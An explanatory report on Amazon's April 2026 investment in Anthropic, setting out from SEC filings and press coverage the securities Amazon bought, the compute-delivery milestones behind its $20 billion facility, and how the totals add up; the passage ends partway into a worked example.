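# The terms of Amazon's April 2026 investment in Anthropic

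## What did Amazon and Anthropic announce in April 2026?

On 20 April 2026, Amazon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, announced that Amazon would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services and chips over ten years. Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic since 2023. The announcements gave few other details about the investment. Most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from documents that both companies later filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

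Several former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon to invest an additional $5 billion in Anthropic* (2026). The San Francisco company sells Claude as a chatbot, a coding tool and a service that other firms build into their own products. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. This legal form requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its first public sale of shares.

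The relevant part of Amazon is Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. AWS accounted for $45.98 billion of Amazon's $201.94 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). AWS also designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, and sells access to AI models, including Claude, through a service called Bedrock. So Amazon is Anthropic's investor, its supplier and one of its sales channels. Amazon announced its first investment in September 2023, committing up to $4 billion for a minority stake. It later announced another $4 billion, bringing the total to $8 billion.

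### The two statements

Amazon and Anthropic each published an account of the April agreement, and both are mostly about computing. Anthropic wrote that it was securing up to 5 gigawatts of capacity for training and running Claude, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. (The industry measures large data centers by the electric power they can draw.) Anthropic urgently needed the capacity. Its annual revenue, projected from its recent pace, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and it admitted that growth in consumer use had made Claude less reliable at peak hours.

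Each statement describes the investment in two sentences of its body. Amazon wrote that it would invest $5 billion "today" and up to $20 billion more "in the future tied to certain commercial milestones", in addition to the earlier $8 billion. Anthropic gave the same three amounts but left out the milestones, so only the words "up to" suggested that the later money might not come. The statements also quote Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, on chips and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, on demand for Claude. Neither executive mentioned the investment in his quote.

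The investment is closely connected to the computing capacity, because the milestones are deliveries of that capacity by Amazon, as the company disclosed in its next quarterly report. Neither announcement indicated this. Amazon introduced the investment with the word "Separately", as though the two were unrelated, and the natural guess in April was that Anthropic had to meet a target of its own.

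Neither company said in its announcement what kind of security Amazon was buying, at what price, or how large a share of Anthropic it would then hold. Neither gave a deadline for paying the $20 billion or explained who would decide when to pay it. Amazon told reporters that it remained a minority investor with no representative on Anthropic's board or on the trust that helps govern the company, the Miami Herald reported. Amazon also attached a standard legal warning to its statement that listed "planned investments" among the matters that are inherently uncertain.

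### Where $25 billion and $33 billion come from

Neither company published a total. Journalists did the addition, and they got different answers depending on whether they counted the money from earlier years.

| Part of the sum | Amount | Position on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investments since 2023 | $8 billion | Already paid |
| New investment | $5 billion | Payable at once |
| Later investment | Up to $20 billion | Conditional |
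| New money only | Up to $25 billion | |
| All money since 2023 | Up to $33 billion | |

Reuters' *Amazon to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic* (2026) counts only the new money. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* has the same figure in its headline, but later gives a "total potential" investment of about $33 billion, which includes Amazon's earlier investment. Both figures are correct. The Miami Herald more cautiously put only the $5 billion in its headline.

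Both totals are maximums, and Amazon has not paid either amount. The Next Web noted at the time that Amazon was not writing a check for $25 billion. On the day of the announcement, the amount paid was $13 billion, counting the $5 billion due at once. Amazon's first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) states that none of the other $20 billion was available to Anthropic at the start. Amazon has to deliver capacity before any of that money becomes available, and Anthropic can then choose whether to take it. By the end of June, Amazon had paid $18 billion in all.

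According to a later disclosure, Amazon also holds an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future sales of shares. Every dollar Amazon invests through the option reduces the $20 billion by a dollar, so the maximum under these agreements remains $33 billion.

### The financial terms

The filings use a handful of terms from corporate finance. The small examples here are invented.

A *convertible note* is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and may convert the loan at $10 a share. If the shares rise to $50, the investor converts the loan into ten shares worth $500. If the company does badly, the investor doesn't convert and is still owed $100. Amazon invested all of its first $8 billion through convertible notes.

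*Preferred stock* is a class of shares that ranks ahead of common stock in some respects, most often in the order of payment when the company is sold or closes down. If an investor pays $50 for preferred stock with a first claim on the proceeds, and the company later sells for $60, the investor gets $50 and the holders of common stock divide the remaining $10.

A *nonvoting share* gives its owner part of the company's value but no ordinary vote. Someone who owns 10 nonvoting shares in a company with 100 shares collects a tenth of any dividend but has no say in electing directors. Amazon's $5 billion investment in April 2026 bought nonvoting preferred stock. In *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026), Newsquawk calls this the established way for cloud companies to invest in AI developers, because it gives them a financial interest without control.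 Anthropic also has a nonvoting common stock, Class N, held mainly by its strategic business partners.

In a *funding round*, a private company sells new shares to investors, usually at a single price. The company's *valuation* is that price multiplied by its total number of shares. If a company with 90 shares sells 10 new ones for $1 each, its valuation is $90 before the sale and $100 after it.

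Anthropic said that Amazon's April investment valued it at $350 billion, not including the new funding. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) compared this with the $380 billion valuation of Anthropic's February round and took the lower figure as a sign that Amazon had won better terms than other recent investors. But the two figures look like the same price before and after adding the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February. Amazon's later accounts fit this reading, since they list the April purchase under Series G, the February round. Amazon's advantage was probably that it paid the February price in April, when other investors were already offering to buy at valuations above $800 billion. By June, the valuation was $965 billion, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

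A *financing facility* is a promise to provide money up to a limit, from which the recipient can take as much as it wants once certain conditions are met. For example, a bank might promise a builder up to $100 and make another $25 available as each of four floors is finished. After two floors, the builder may take up to $50 but doesn't have to take any. Amazon's $20 billion is a facility, but an unusual one, because Amazon both provides the money and has to do the building.

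A *liquidity event* is an event after which holders of a private company's shares can trade them. For example, employees may have no practical way to sell their shares while the company is private, but they can sell at the market price on any trading day once it lists on a stock exchange. In the agreement with Amazon, a stock market listing by Anthropic counts as a liquidity event and begins the countdown to the facility's expiry.

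### The documents

As a listed company, Amazon must file a report called a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of its financial year. Anthropic was private in April and had no such duty. Until it applied to sell shares to the public, almost everything known about the terms therefore came from Amazon's side. In order of date, the main documents are these:

- **20 April 2026, the two announcements.** They gave the amounts and the phrase "certain commercial milestones".
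- **Amazon's 10-Q for the quarter to 31 March.** Amazon signed the agreement after the quarter had closed, and described it in one dense paragraph as a later event. This is the most important single source. In it Amazon first disclosed that the $5 billion had bought nonvoting preferred stock, that the $20 billion was a facility, that deliveries of computing capacity would open it, and that Anthropic could draw on it "at its discretion". The paragraph also covers what Amazon receives in exchange, when the facility expires and Amazon's $5 billion option.
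- **Amazon's 10-Q for the quarter to 30 June.** This report brought the payments up to date. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon recorded a second $5 billion purchase, in the funding round of May 2026, and put the amount left under the facility at $15 billion. In its results for the same quarter Amazon (2026) also reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax, which came mainly from its investments in Anthropic.
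- **26 October, Anthropic's S-1 and its exhibits.** Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft to the SEC in confidence, but the public first saw the document in October. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the company for people who may buy its shares. Here Anthropic put a firmer number on its promise to AWS: at least $110 billion by April 2036. It attached 33 exhibits, including financing agreements with AWS.
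- **Amazon's 10-Q for the quarter to 30 September.** It carries the accounts forward by three months. Amazon announced the quarter's results on 29 October, and they show how far Anthropic now moves its profits. Net income fell by 2.4% from a year earlier, Xinhua reported, mainly because the earlier quarter had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.
- **November, the amended prospectus.** Anthropic had amended the S-1 by 2 November, when Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported on the new version, and it filed a further amendment on 10 November. With accounts from both companies in hand, outsiders could now check one against the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, did so and found that Amazon and Anthropic value the same convertible notes $15.7 billion apart.

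Where the sources differ on the terms, the filings deserve more weight than the announcements of 20 April and the news stories based on them, because the 10-Qs are formal reports under securities law and the announcements are publicity. However, the accounts in the 10-Qs are unaudited, and Anthropic warned on the cover of its October S-1 that the information was incomplete and might change.

The exhibits contain the contracts themselves, but they settle only some of the remaining questions because Anthropic blacked out large sections of the commercial agreements. An SEC rule allows a company to withhold details that it treats as confidential and that are not material, meaning not important to investors' decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the exhibits disclose a 12% limit on Amazon's stake but omit several of the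 prices at which notes convert into shares, and the units of computing capacity that trigger Amazon's funding. The public can see that deliveries open the facility, but not how much capacity Amazon must deliver to release a given amount of money.

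## What has Amazon paid so far, and for which securities?

By 30 June 2026, Amazon had paid Anthropic $18 billion. It spent the first $8 billion on convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. It spent the other $10 billion on nonvoting preferred stock in two equal purchases, one in April 2026 and one in May.

The table below lists the payments in order. Series G and Series H are Anthropic's funding rounds of February and May 2026. The amounts come from Amazon's accounts, except for the first instalment, which comes from Kando, an online database of financial transactions. The valuations include the money raised in each round and come from *Anthropic stock*, a data page run by Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares.

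| When Amazon paid | Amount | Security | Anthropic's latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | $1.25 billion | Convertible note | $4.55 billion (May 2023) |
| Later payments to the end of 2024 | About $4.05 billion | Convertible notes | Up to $18.4 billion (March 2024) |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.3 billion | Convertible note | $61.5 billion (March 2025) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | Convertible note | $183 billion (September 2025) |
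| April 2026 | $5 billion | Series G nonvoting preferred stock | $380 billion (February 2026) |
| May 2026 | $5 billion | Series H nonvoting preferred stock | $965 billion (May 2026) |
| Total | $18 billion | | |

### The $8 billion in notes

The most detailed record of the early payments is in the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in Amazon's annual report for 2025. Amazon invested $5.3 billion in Anthropic between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2024. It added $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the fourth.

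Amazon doesn't break down the $5.3 billion there, but its two public commitments of $4 billion each allow a good guess. If Amazon finished paying the first commitment before it started on the second, it had paid $1.3 billion of the second by the end of 2024. The two instalments of 2025, which total $2.7 billion, would then have completed the second commitment in three nearly equal parts.

Anthropic's valuation rose about fortyfold between the first and last of these payments. The valuations beside the notes in the table are only background, because Amazon did not buy shares at those prices. An investor who buys a note can put off deciding what the company is worth. The important price is the one at which the note later converts into shares, and Rijo found that Anthropic has blacked out several of those prices in its published contracts.

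The final prospectus gives an average conversion price for the notes still outstanding at the listing in November 2026. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that these notes had a principal (the sum originally lent) of $6.2 billion and could convert into 1.84 billion shares of Class N stock, at an average of about $3.37 a share. Buyers in the listing paid $83 a share. Amazon's early investment therefore accounts for much more of its holding than the amount suggests.

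Amazon's accounts show that the $5.3 billion it had invested by the end of 2024 went into notes, none of which converted until 2025. Forge's data nevertheless list Amazon as a buyer of shares in 2024, including about $2.8 billion of stock on 22 November. The November entries carry prices of $56.09, $53.28 and $50.48. The first is the price that investors paid in the March 2025 round, and the others are 5% and 10% below it. The entries therefore probably record conversions, perhaps by another investor, under the wrong date. The table leaves them out because they are not extra payments by Amazon.

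### How some of the notes became stock

No cash changes hands when a note converts, so the conversions changed what Amazon held without adding anything to the $18 billion.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, which compares that quarter with the first quarter of 2025, Amazon mentioned a conversion into nonvoting preferred stock in each quarter. The annual report shows another conversion in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic closed a funding round in each of these three quarters (in March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026), so the rounds probably triggered the conversions.

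Amazon did not publish how much of the notes it converted each time, but its accounts allow an estimate. It records the notes at their estimated market value and states how much of that value is unrealized gain. Subtracting the gain leaves roughly what Amazon paid for the notes it still holds:

- At the end of 2025, the notes stood at $45.8 billion, including a gain of $39.5 billion. The remaining cost was $6.3 billion, so about $1.7 billion of the original $8 billion had converted.
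- At the end of March 2026, they stood at $42.2 billion, including a gain of $36.3 billion. The remaining cost was $5.9 billion, so about $2.1 billion had converted.

The $6.2 billion of principal in the final prospectus implies that Amazon converted slightly less, about $1.8 billion. Interest added to the notes could explain the difference. Either way, Amazon had converted only about a quarter of its notes into stock before the listing.

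Amazon probably converted notes at $20.93 a share in the September 2025 round. According to Forge, new investors in that round paid $140.97 a share, but one block of 20.1 million shares went for $20.93 each. A noteholder who received that block by conversion would have made about $2.4 billion on paper, and Amazon recorded a gain of about $2.3 billion on its conversion that quarter. Some doubt remains because similar blocks in the March 2025 and February 2026 rounds fit Amazon's figures less well.

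Cape Fear Advisors report a further conversion at the listing, when part of the notes became 292.8 million shares of Class N stock, about 16% of the shares the notes could convert into. The ownership cap kept the rest from converting immediately, so Amazon received new "rollover" notes for that part. These convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic must repay in cash whatever has not converted when they fall due. Amazon's preferred stock also converted at the listing.

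### The April purchase and its price

Amazon had paid the first $5 billion of its 2026 investment by the time it filed its first-quarter report, which did not give the stock's series or price. The second-quarter report lists the purchase as Series G, according to EconoTimes. Forge puts the price new investors paid in that round at $259.14 a share. At that price, $5 billion would buy about 19.3 million shares, or 1.3% of a company valued at $380 billion.

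The series name alone does not establish the price, because Forge lists some small blocks of Series G stock below the main price, including one at $233.22, which is 10% lower. Forge's Series G entries add up to the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February, so they do not include Amazon's April shares.

The $350 billion valuation that Anthropic announced for the deal is better evidence. It matches the February pre-money valuation, whereas a 10% discount for Amazon would have made it about $315 billion.

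Amazon's accounts allow a rough check on the price it paid in April. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes the second-quarter report, in which Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion because of the prices in Anthropic's funding rounds. Amazon had recorded its older preferred stock at $32.0 billion at the end of March, and it added $5 billion in April. If all $37 billion was recorded at the February price of $259.14 a share until Series H set a new price of $589.01, the increase would be about $47 billion. If Amazon had instead paid a price in April that valued Anthropic at $800 billion, the increase would be less than $42 billion. The reported increase is larger than either, perhaps because Amazon's older stock was recorded at somewhat below the February price, but it is much closer to the first.

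The filings confirm which series Amazon bought, and all the other evidence suggests it paid the February price. However, no filing directly states the April price per share.

### Did Amazon get a discount?

In April, Amazon paid the same price that investors had paid in February. By then, investors were willing to pay more than twice as much.

The Miami Herald had reported offers that valued Anthropic at more than $800 billion. At $800 billion, $5 billion would have bought about 0.6% of the company, less than half of what Amazon received. Reported offers are weak evidence of a price, because bidders can withdraw them and the terms may never become public, but the Series H round soon supported these. On 28 May, 38 days after the Amazon deal, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion in that round at a valuation of $965 billion, or $900 billion before the new money. At the Series H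 price, the shares that Amazon had bought for $5 billion were worth about $11.4 billion.

Neither company explained the price in its announcement, nor did Amazon in its first-quarter report. The most likely explanation is that the stock was part of a larger deal, in which Amazon also agreed to supply computing capacity that Anthropic urgently needed and to provide the $20 billion facility. Measured against the $800 billion offers, the low price cost Anthropic's other shareholders roughly $6 billion. The cloud contract is worth more than $100 billion, so modestly better terms on it could have made up for that loss.

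The companies may also have settled the price some weeks before they announced the deal, when the February round was still the best evidence of what Anthropic was worth.

The lack of voting rights is a poor explanation. Investors may well pay a little less for nonvoting stock, but they are unlikely to pay less than half as much. Amazon also bought nonvoting stock in May, in a round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

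### The May purchase and the $33 billion maximum

Amazon's second $5 billion of 2026 was part of Series H. Anthropic (2026) said the $65 billion round included $15 billion of "previously committed investments" from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services, including $5 billion from Amazon. At the main Series H price of $589.01 a share, $5 billion buys about 8.5 million shares, or 0.5% of Anthropic. The same amount bought more than twice as many shares in April.

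After Series H, the two purchases together came to about 1.7% of the company rather than 1.8%, because the new shares issued in that round reduced the April stake from about 1.3% to about 1.2%. They are a small part of Amazon's total holding, most of which came from the notes. At the November listing price, Amazon's and Google's stakes were together worth more than $300 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

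(The share prices in Forge's data are not comparable with the listing price of $83. The Series H price and valuation imply about 1.6 billion shares, while Anthropic had 13.2 billion outstanding after the listing, so it must have divided its shares into smaller ones in between.)

The May purchase did not raise the most that Amazon might pay, because money invested through Amazon's $5 billion option comes off the facility's limit. The maximum was therefore the same before and after the purchase:

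| | Paid | Left under the facility | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the April purchase | $13 billion | $20 billion | $33 billion |
| After the May purchase | $18 billion | $15 billion | $33 billion |

The original maximum already includes the $5 billion May purchase, so adding the two to get $38 billion counts that money twice. A Newsquawk headline reports that Amazon invested $10 billion in Anthropic preferred stock during the second quarter of 2026. That figure includes the April purchase, so adding the two would also double-count.

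Anthropic could have drawn the $5 billion from the facility only after Amazon had delivered enough computing capacity. Because Amazon chose in May to invest the money in Series H instead, Anthropic received it without waiting for that capacity.

The type of security also shows that the May payment was not a draw. When Anthropic draws on the facility, Amazon receives new convertible notes or, after a liquidity event, common stock. In May, Amazon received preferred stock. The remaining $15 billion was the unused part of the limit, and Anthropic could not necessarily draw any of it yet.

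Amazon also did not buy shares in the private sale that accompanied the November listing. Cape Fear Advisors reports that seven of Anthropic's other suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of shares in that sale at the listing price.

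## What are the "commercial milestones"?

The milestones are amounts of computing capacity that Amazon must deliver to Anthropic, and meeting each one makes part of the $20 billion facility available. The amounts have not been made public.

### From the announcement to the quarterly report

Amazon's April announcement referred only to "certain commercial milestones". In its first-quarter 10-Q, in a note on investments that don't trade on a market, Amazon wrote that money becomes available to Anthropic "as we reach certain delivery milestones of compute capacity". Here "we" means Amazon.

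The money therefore depends on Amazon delivering capacity. If Amazon delivers on time, the money becomes available even in a year when Anthropic's sales fall, but Anthropic can't draw any of it if Amazon delivers no capacity, however fast those sales grow.

Amazon's description of the facility does not use the phrase "commercial milestones", so the link between the two documents is an inference. It is a safe inference because both describe up to $20 billion for Anthropic on top of the same $5 billion purchase, and there is no sign of a second commitment of that size. The word "commercial" probably refers to Amazon's cloud contract with Anthropic, which Amazon calls a "commercial arrangement" throughout the 10-Q. The milestones would then be part of that contract.

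A reader in April could not have known what the "commercial milestones" were. The term often means a sales target. In drug licensing, for example, it is usually a level of annual sales at which the seller of a medicine owes its inventor another payment.

The next paragraph of the same note, which describes Amazon's investment in OpenAI, supports the plain reading of "we". It lists "OpenAI meeting specified milestones" among the events that oblige Amazon to buy more shares. Amazon evidently distinguishes between milestones it must reach and milestones the other company must reach.

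Amazon also disclosed that the amended cloud contract includes obligations "related to the performance of AWS chips". It did not say who owes them, but it is probably Amazon, which designs the chips and runs the data centers. Amazon did not connect the obligations to the facility either, but they could still affect its timing, for instance if a delivery counts toward a milestone only once the chips work as promised.

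### How the press described the condition

Reporters in April had little information beyond the announcements, and they described the milestones differently. The Next Web wrote that most of the new capital was "contingent on performance" but did not say whose. Most readers would assume it meant Anthropic's, since the article was about an investment in Anthropic. *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon*, which drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, said the money depended on whether "the partnership" achieved the milestones. That wording includes Amazon, but it still suggests a test of business success.

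Anthropic decides whether to draw on the $20 billion facility, and Amazon's option covers only $5 billion. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) incorrectly described the $20 billion as an option for Amazon to invest more.

The useful evidence for predicting when Amazon will pay the $20 billion is how quickly it can build data centers and fill them with chips. Anthropic's revenue is little help in predicting the timing under the actual terms. Someone who mistook the milestones for sales targets would rely on that revenue, which was growing so fast in April that they might have expected Amazon to pay the full amount within months.

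The legal warning in Amazon's April statement contained one clue. It listed planned investments, "expected compute capacities" and the "delivery timing of Trainium chips" among the uncertainties. Such lists are routine, and Amazon did not connect these items. But under the terms it later disclosed, late delivery of chips can delay its investment.

### What Anthropic published and what it blacked out

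Exhibits 4.3 to 4.7 of the prospectus are five financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom. According to Rijo, they include the milestones that release Amazon's money, and Amazon's funding depends on units of capacity. This agrees with the 10-Q, but Anthropic blacked out the units.

Anthropic can withhold confidential, immaterial details under Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must disclose in their filings. It must mark each omission, which it did with three asterisks in brackets.

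Since 2019, companies have not needed the SEC's permission before making such cuts. The SEC's staff can ask to see the full text afterward and make the company restore it. The gaps in the Amazon agreement therefore reflect Anthropic's judgment that investors don't need the numbers.

There is a reasonable case for that judgment. The $15 billion left under the facility in June was about 1.4% of Anthropic's roughly $1.1 trillion value at the listing price. Competitors might also use the numbers to work out how fast Amazon plans to build for Anthropic. But issuing new securities to Amazon would dilute other shareholders, who can't estimate when that might happen without the numbers.

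Lifting the redactions might not fully explain the milestones, because they arise under the cloud contract, which Anthropic does not seem to have published. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits includes two office leases, a chip lease and a credit agreement, but no cloud contract with AWS. That contract may define exactly what counts as a delivery. For example, capacity might count as delivered when Amazon switches on the machines, or only after Anthropic has tested and accepted them.

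#### Does Anthropic have to meet a condition too?

No published account of the exhibits describes a sales target or similar test that Anthropic must meet to get Amazon's money. Rijo lists the details withheld from the Google and Amazon agreements, with revenue targets for Google's funding and capacity units for Amazon's. He would probably have mentioned a revenue target for Amazon's funding if there were one. Amazon's summary in the 10-Q also includes no such condition.

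This is good evidence but not proof, because the blacked-out passages could contain another condition. Financing contracts also commonly let the provider refuse to pay if the recipient is insolvent or has broken the agreement, and this one may well do the same. Such a clause would protect Amazon without making the facility conditional on Anthropic's sales.

Anthropic may have some influence over the pace in practice. Amazon can deliver capacity only if Anthropic is ready to use the chips, and 5 gigawatts is a maximum, so Anthropic may have some choice about how much to order. How much choice the contract gives it is not public.

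#### Why the missing units matter

How quickly the $20 billion becomes available depends heavily on the redacted figures. Two hypothetical schedules, both consistent with everything the companies have disclosed, show the difference. If the money becomes available evenly as Amazon delivers 5 gigawatts, each gigawatt releases $4 billion, and one-fifth of the facility is available after the first. If the milestones cover only the first 2 gigawatts, each releases $10 billion, and half of the facility is available after the first.

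It is also unclear which unit the contract uses. Both companies described the deal in gigawatts, but the contract could instead use the number of chips or their processing power. The choice would matter more as the chips improve. Amazon said in its fourth-quarter 2025 results that its coming Trainium4 chip would have six times the performance of Trainium3 in FP4, a low-precision number format that speeds up AI calculations. One Trainium4 chip could therefore do as much to open the facility as six Trainium3 chips if the contract were based on FP4 performance, but only as much as one if it were based on the number of chips.

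### The public delivery schedule

The companies have published a rough timetable for the capacity itself. The dates below come from Anthropic's April announcement, except the Trainium4 date, which comes from Amazon's fourth-quarter 2025 results.

| When | Capacity due |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | "Significant" Trainium2 capacity |
| Later in 2026 | Trainium3 capacity on a large scale |
| By the end of 2026 | Nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 together |
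| From 2027 | First deliveries of Trainium4 to AWS customers |
| No date given | The rest of the "up to" 5 gigawatts |

Anthropic described the 5 gigawatts as new capacity. In April it was already using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude. It had also worked with Amazon on Project Rainier, a very large cluster of computers. Anthropic expected the new agreement to provide "meaningful compute" within three months (by about 20 July). Some of the capacity is for running Claude in Asia and Europe, closer to customers.

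The early part of this timetable relied on chips Amazon could already make. Trainium2 was in wide use, and Amazon had said in its fourth-quarter results that customers were running production work on Trainium3. The difficulty was getting enough chips, since Amazon expected customers to reserve nearly all of its Trainium3 supply by mid-2026.

The agreement also covers Graviton, Amazon's line of general-purpose processors. The Next Web reported that Anthropic would get tens of millions of Graviton cores (the processing units on a chip). Neither company has said whether these count toward the 5 gigawatts or the milestones.

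The published dates become much vaguer after 2026. Nearly 1 gigawatt is about a fifth of the maximum, and the companies have given no deadline for the rest. Anthropic's spending commitment runs until April 2036, so deliveries could continue for years.

The milestones may not follow this timetable. The first could be a small amount of Trainium2 capacity that Amazon was due to deliver by June, or the full gigawatt due in December. Even if Amazon meets the public target for the end of 2026, outsiders won't be able to tell from that alone how much of the facility is open.

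### What has Amazon delivered so far?

As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published a figure for the capacity Amazon has delivered under the April agreement. The available evidence concerns AWS as a whole.

D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported that Jassy told investors on 29 October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is roughly 6,200 chips a day, or 2.25 million a year. If each chip needs one kilowatt of power, including cooling and other equipment, Amazon would add a gigawatt in a little over five months. This estimate is crude because power use varies with the type of chip, but it suggests that Amazon could provide nearly 1 gigawatt for Anthropic by the end of the year.

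However, Anthropic has to share those chips with Amazon's other customers. The day before Jassy's remark, *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported that AWS had more demand than it could meet. Jassy had already said that customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of the year and most of the next.

Amazon's backlog, the value of services that customers have ordered but AWS has not yet provided, shows the size of the queue. It was about $364 billion at the end of March. By July it had reached $496 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*. Anthropic's April promise to spend more than $100 billion probably accounts for most of the increase. In July Amazon also raised its planned capital spending for 2026 by $20 billion, to about $220 billion, because memory chips had become more expensive.

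AWS's sales are another indirect sign of progress. Amazon (2026) reported that they grew by 39.3% in the year to the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years. Demand already exceeded supply, so AWS could hardly have grown that fast without bringing a lot of new capacity into use. But the sales figures don't show how much of that capacity went to Anthropic.

#### Has Amazon reached a milestone?

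The public evidence doesn't show whether Amazon has met any milestones. EconoTimes reported from Amazon's second-quarter accounts that $15 billion was still "available" under the facility on 30 June. That doesn't mean Amazon had unlocked the money by meeting milestones, because the figure is only what remained of the limit after Amazon's May purchase. It would be the same whether Amazon had reached several milestones or none.

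The figure does show that Anthropic had not drawn on the facility by the end of June, since a draw would have reduced the limit further. Amazon may not have reached a milestone yet, as the new capacity had only begun to arrive that quarter. Or Amazon may have reached one and Anthropic may have chosen not to draw the money, because it had just raised $65 billion from investors in May and had little need for more cash.

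If Amazon reports that it has received Anthropic securities through the facility, outsiders will know that it has delivered enough capacity to open part of the facility. Until then, the lack of draws is not evidence of how much progress Amazon has made.

### Why tie the money to deliveries?

Anthropic said it wanted the wider deal because it needed capacity, and Jassy cited the performance and low cost of Amazon's chips. Neither company has explained why they made the financing depend on Amazon's deliveries, so any explanation of that condition is inference.

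Timing is the most likely reason the facility appeals to Anthropic. According to Sean, Anthropic must pay AWS at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as Amazon delivers that capacity. Its bills will therefore rise as new data centers open, and the facility makes money available at about the same time. Anthropic also avoids giving Amazon more securities before it needs the cash.

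A condition based on deliveries is also safer for Anthropic than a sales target would be. A company that misses its sales targets is usually short of money, and other investors may be reluctant to help, so a sales target would cut off Amazon's money just when Anthropic needed it most. Under the delivery condition, Anthropic can still draw the money after a year of poor sales, provided that Amazon has delivered.

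Linking the money to deliveries also gives Amazon some protection, because its financial commitment grows only as Anthropic becomes a larger customer. If Amazon had made the full $20 billion available in April, Anthropic could have taken the cash long before AWS had the capacity to serve it, and might have spent the money with another supplier.

The condition also spreads out the demands on Amazon's cash. In the year to September, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in. If construction falls behind, Amazon won't have to provide the related financing to Anthropic in the meantime.

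If Amazon is late, Anthropic would have less computing capacity than it planned for and, because of that protection, would also have to wait for the money. The facility has no obvious penalty for lateness, since a missed milestone only postpones Amazon's duty to pay. Amazon's main reason to deliver on time is that it can't charge Anthropic for capacity it hasn't built. The cloud contract may include penalties for late delivery, but neither company has disclosed any.

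## How does the $20 billion facility work?

The facility gives Anthropic the right to sell new securities to Amazon for cash, up to a limit and until a deadline. The limit, originally $20 billion, has stood at $15 billion since Amazon used its option in May 2026. Anthropic does not appear to have drawn any of it.

### From signing to payment

Part of the facility becomes available each time Amazon reaches a delivery milestone, but Anthropic receives no money until it requests it. Anthropic can apparently draw all, some or none of the available amount.

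Amazon receives new convertible notes for its cash before a liquidity event and can receive common stock after one. The facility expires 30 months after that event, so it had no end date while Anthropic was private. Expiry ends only the right to make new draws, so it should not affect securities Amazon has already bought.

The facility provides cash, which matters because not all of Anthropic's financing does. Its agreement with the chip company Broadcom provides up to $42 billion in exchange for notes, but Rijo found that those notes can only cover rent on equipment and never bring in cash. Amazon mentioned no restriction on how Anthropic may spend the money it draws.

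The facility also differs from a revolving credit line, which lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again. Amazon described the $20 billion as an aggregate maximum, so a draw probably uses up part of the limit permanently. Anthropic also has a revolving credit line, which is easy to confuse with Amazon's facility. Shortly before the public filing for its listing, Anthropic was about to expand that line to $15 billion, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. The remainder of Amazon's facility is also $15 billion. Morgan Stanley was leading the work on the credit line, which is unrelated to Amazon's deliveries.

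### Who decides what?

| Decision | Who makes it | What limits the choice |
|---|---|---|
| How soon parts of the facility open | Mainly Amazon, through the pace of its deliveries | Amazon's duties under the cloud contract |
| Whether, when and how much to draw | Anthropic | The open amount and the expiry date |
| Whether to pay for a valid draw | Nobody, because Amazon must pay | Any conditions in the unpublished terms |
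| Whether to use the $5 billion option | Amazon | Anthropic had to be raising money by selling shares |
| Whether to waive the ownership cap | Amazon | None disclosed |

Amazon's own description implies that it must pay, because it agreed to make the money available and left the decision to draw to Anthropic. Amazon also wrote in its first-quarter 10-Q that its maximum loss on investments such as Anthropic generally includes "any future funding commitments" as well as their current carrying value. A company would not normally call money a commitment if it could refuse to pay it.

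Amazon therefore carries a risk that ordinary investors avoid. They can stay out of a company's next funding round if they dislike its prospects, but Amazon may have to buy Anthropic's securities when nobody else wants them. Anthropic can ignore the facility whenever it has a cheaper source of money.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A cloud company promises a startup up to $100 million, and three milestones make $30 million, $30 million and $40 million of it available. The startup draws $20 million before it lists on a stock exchange and $25 million afterward. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

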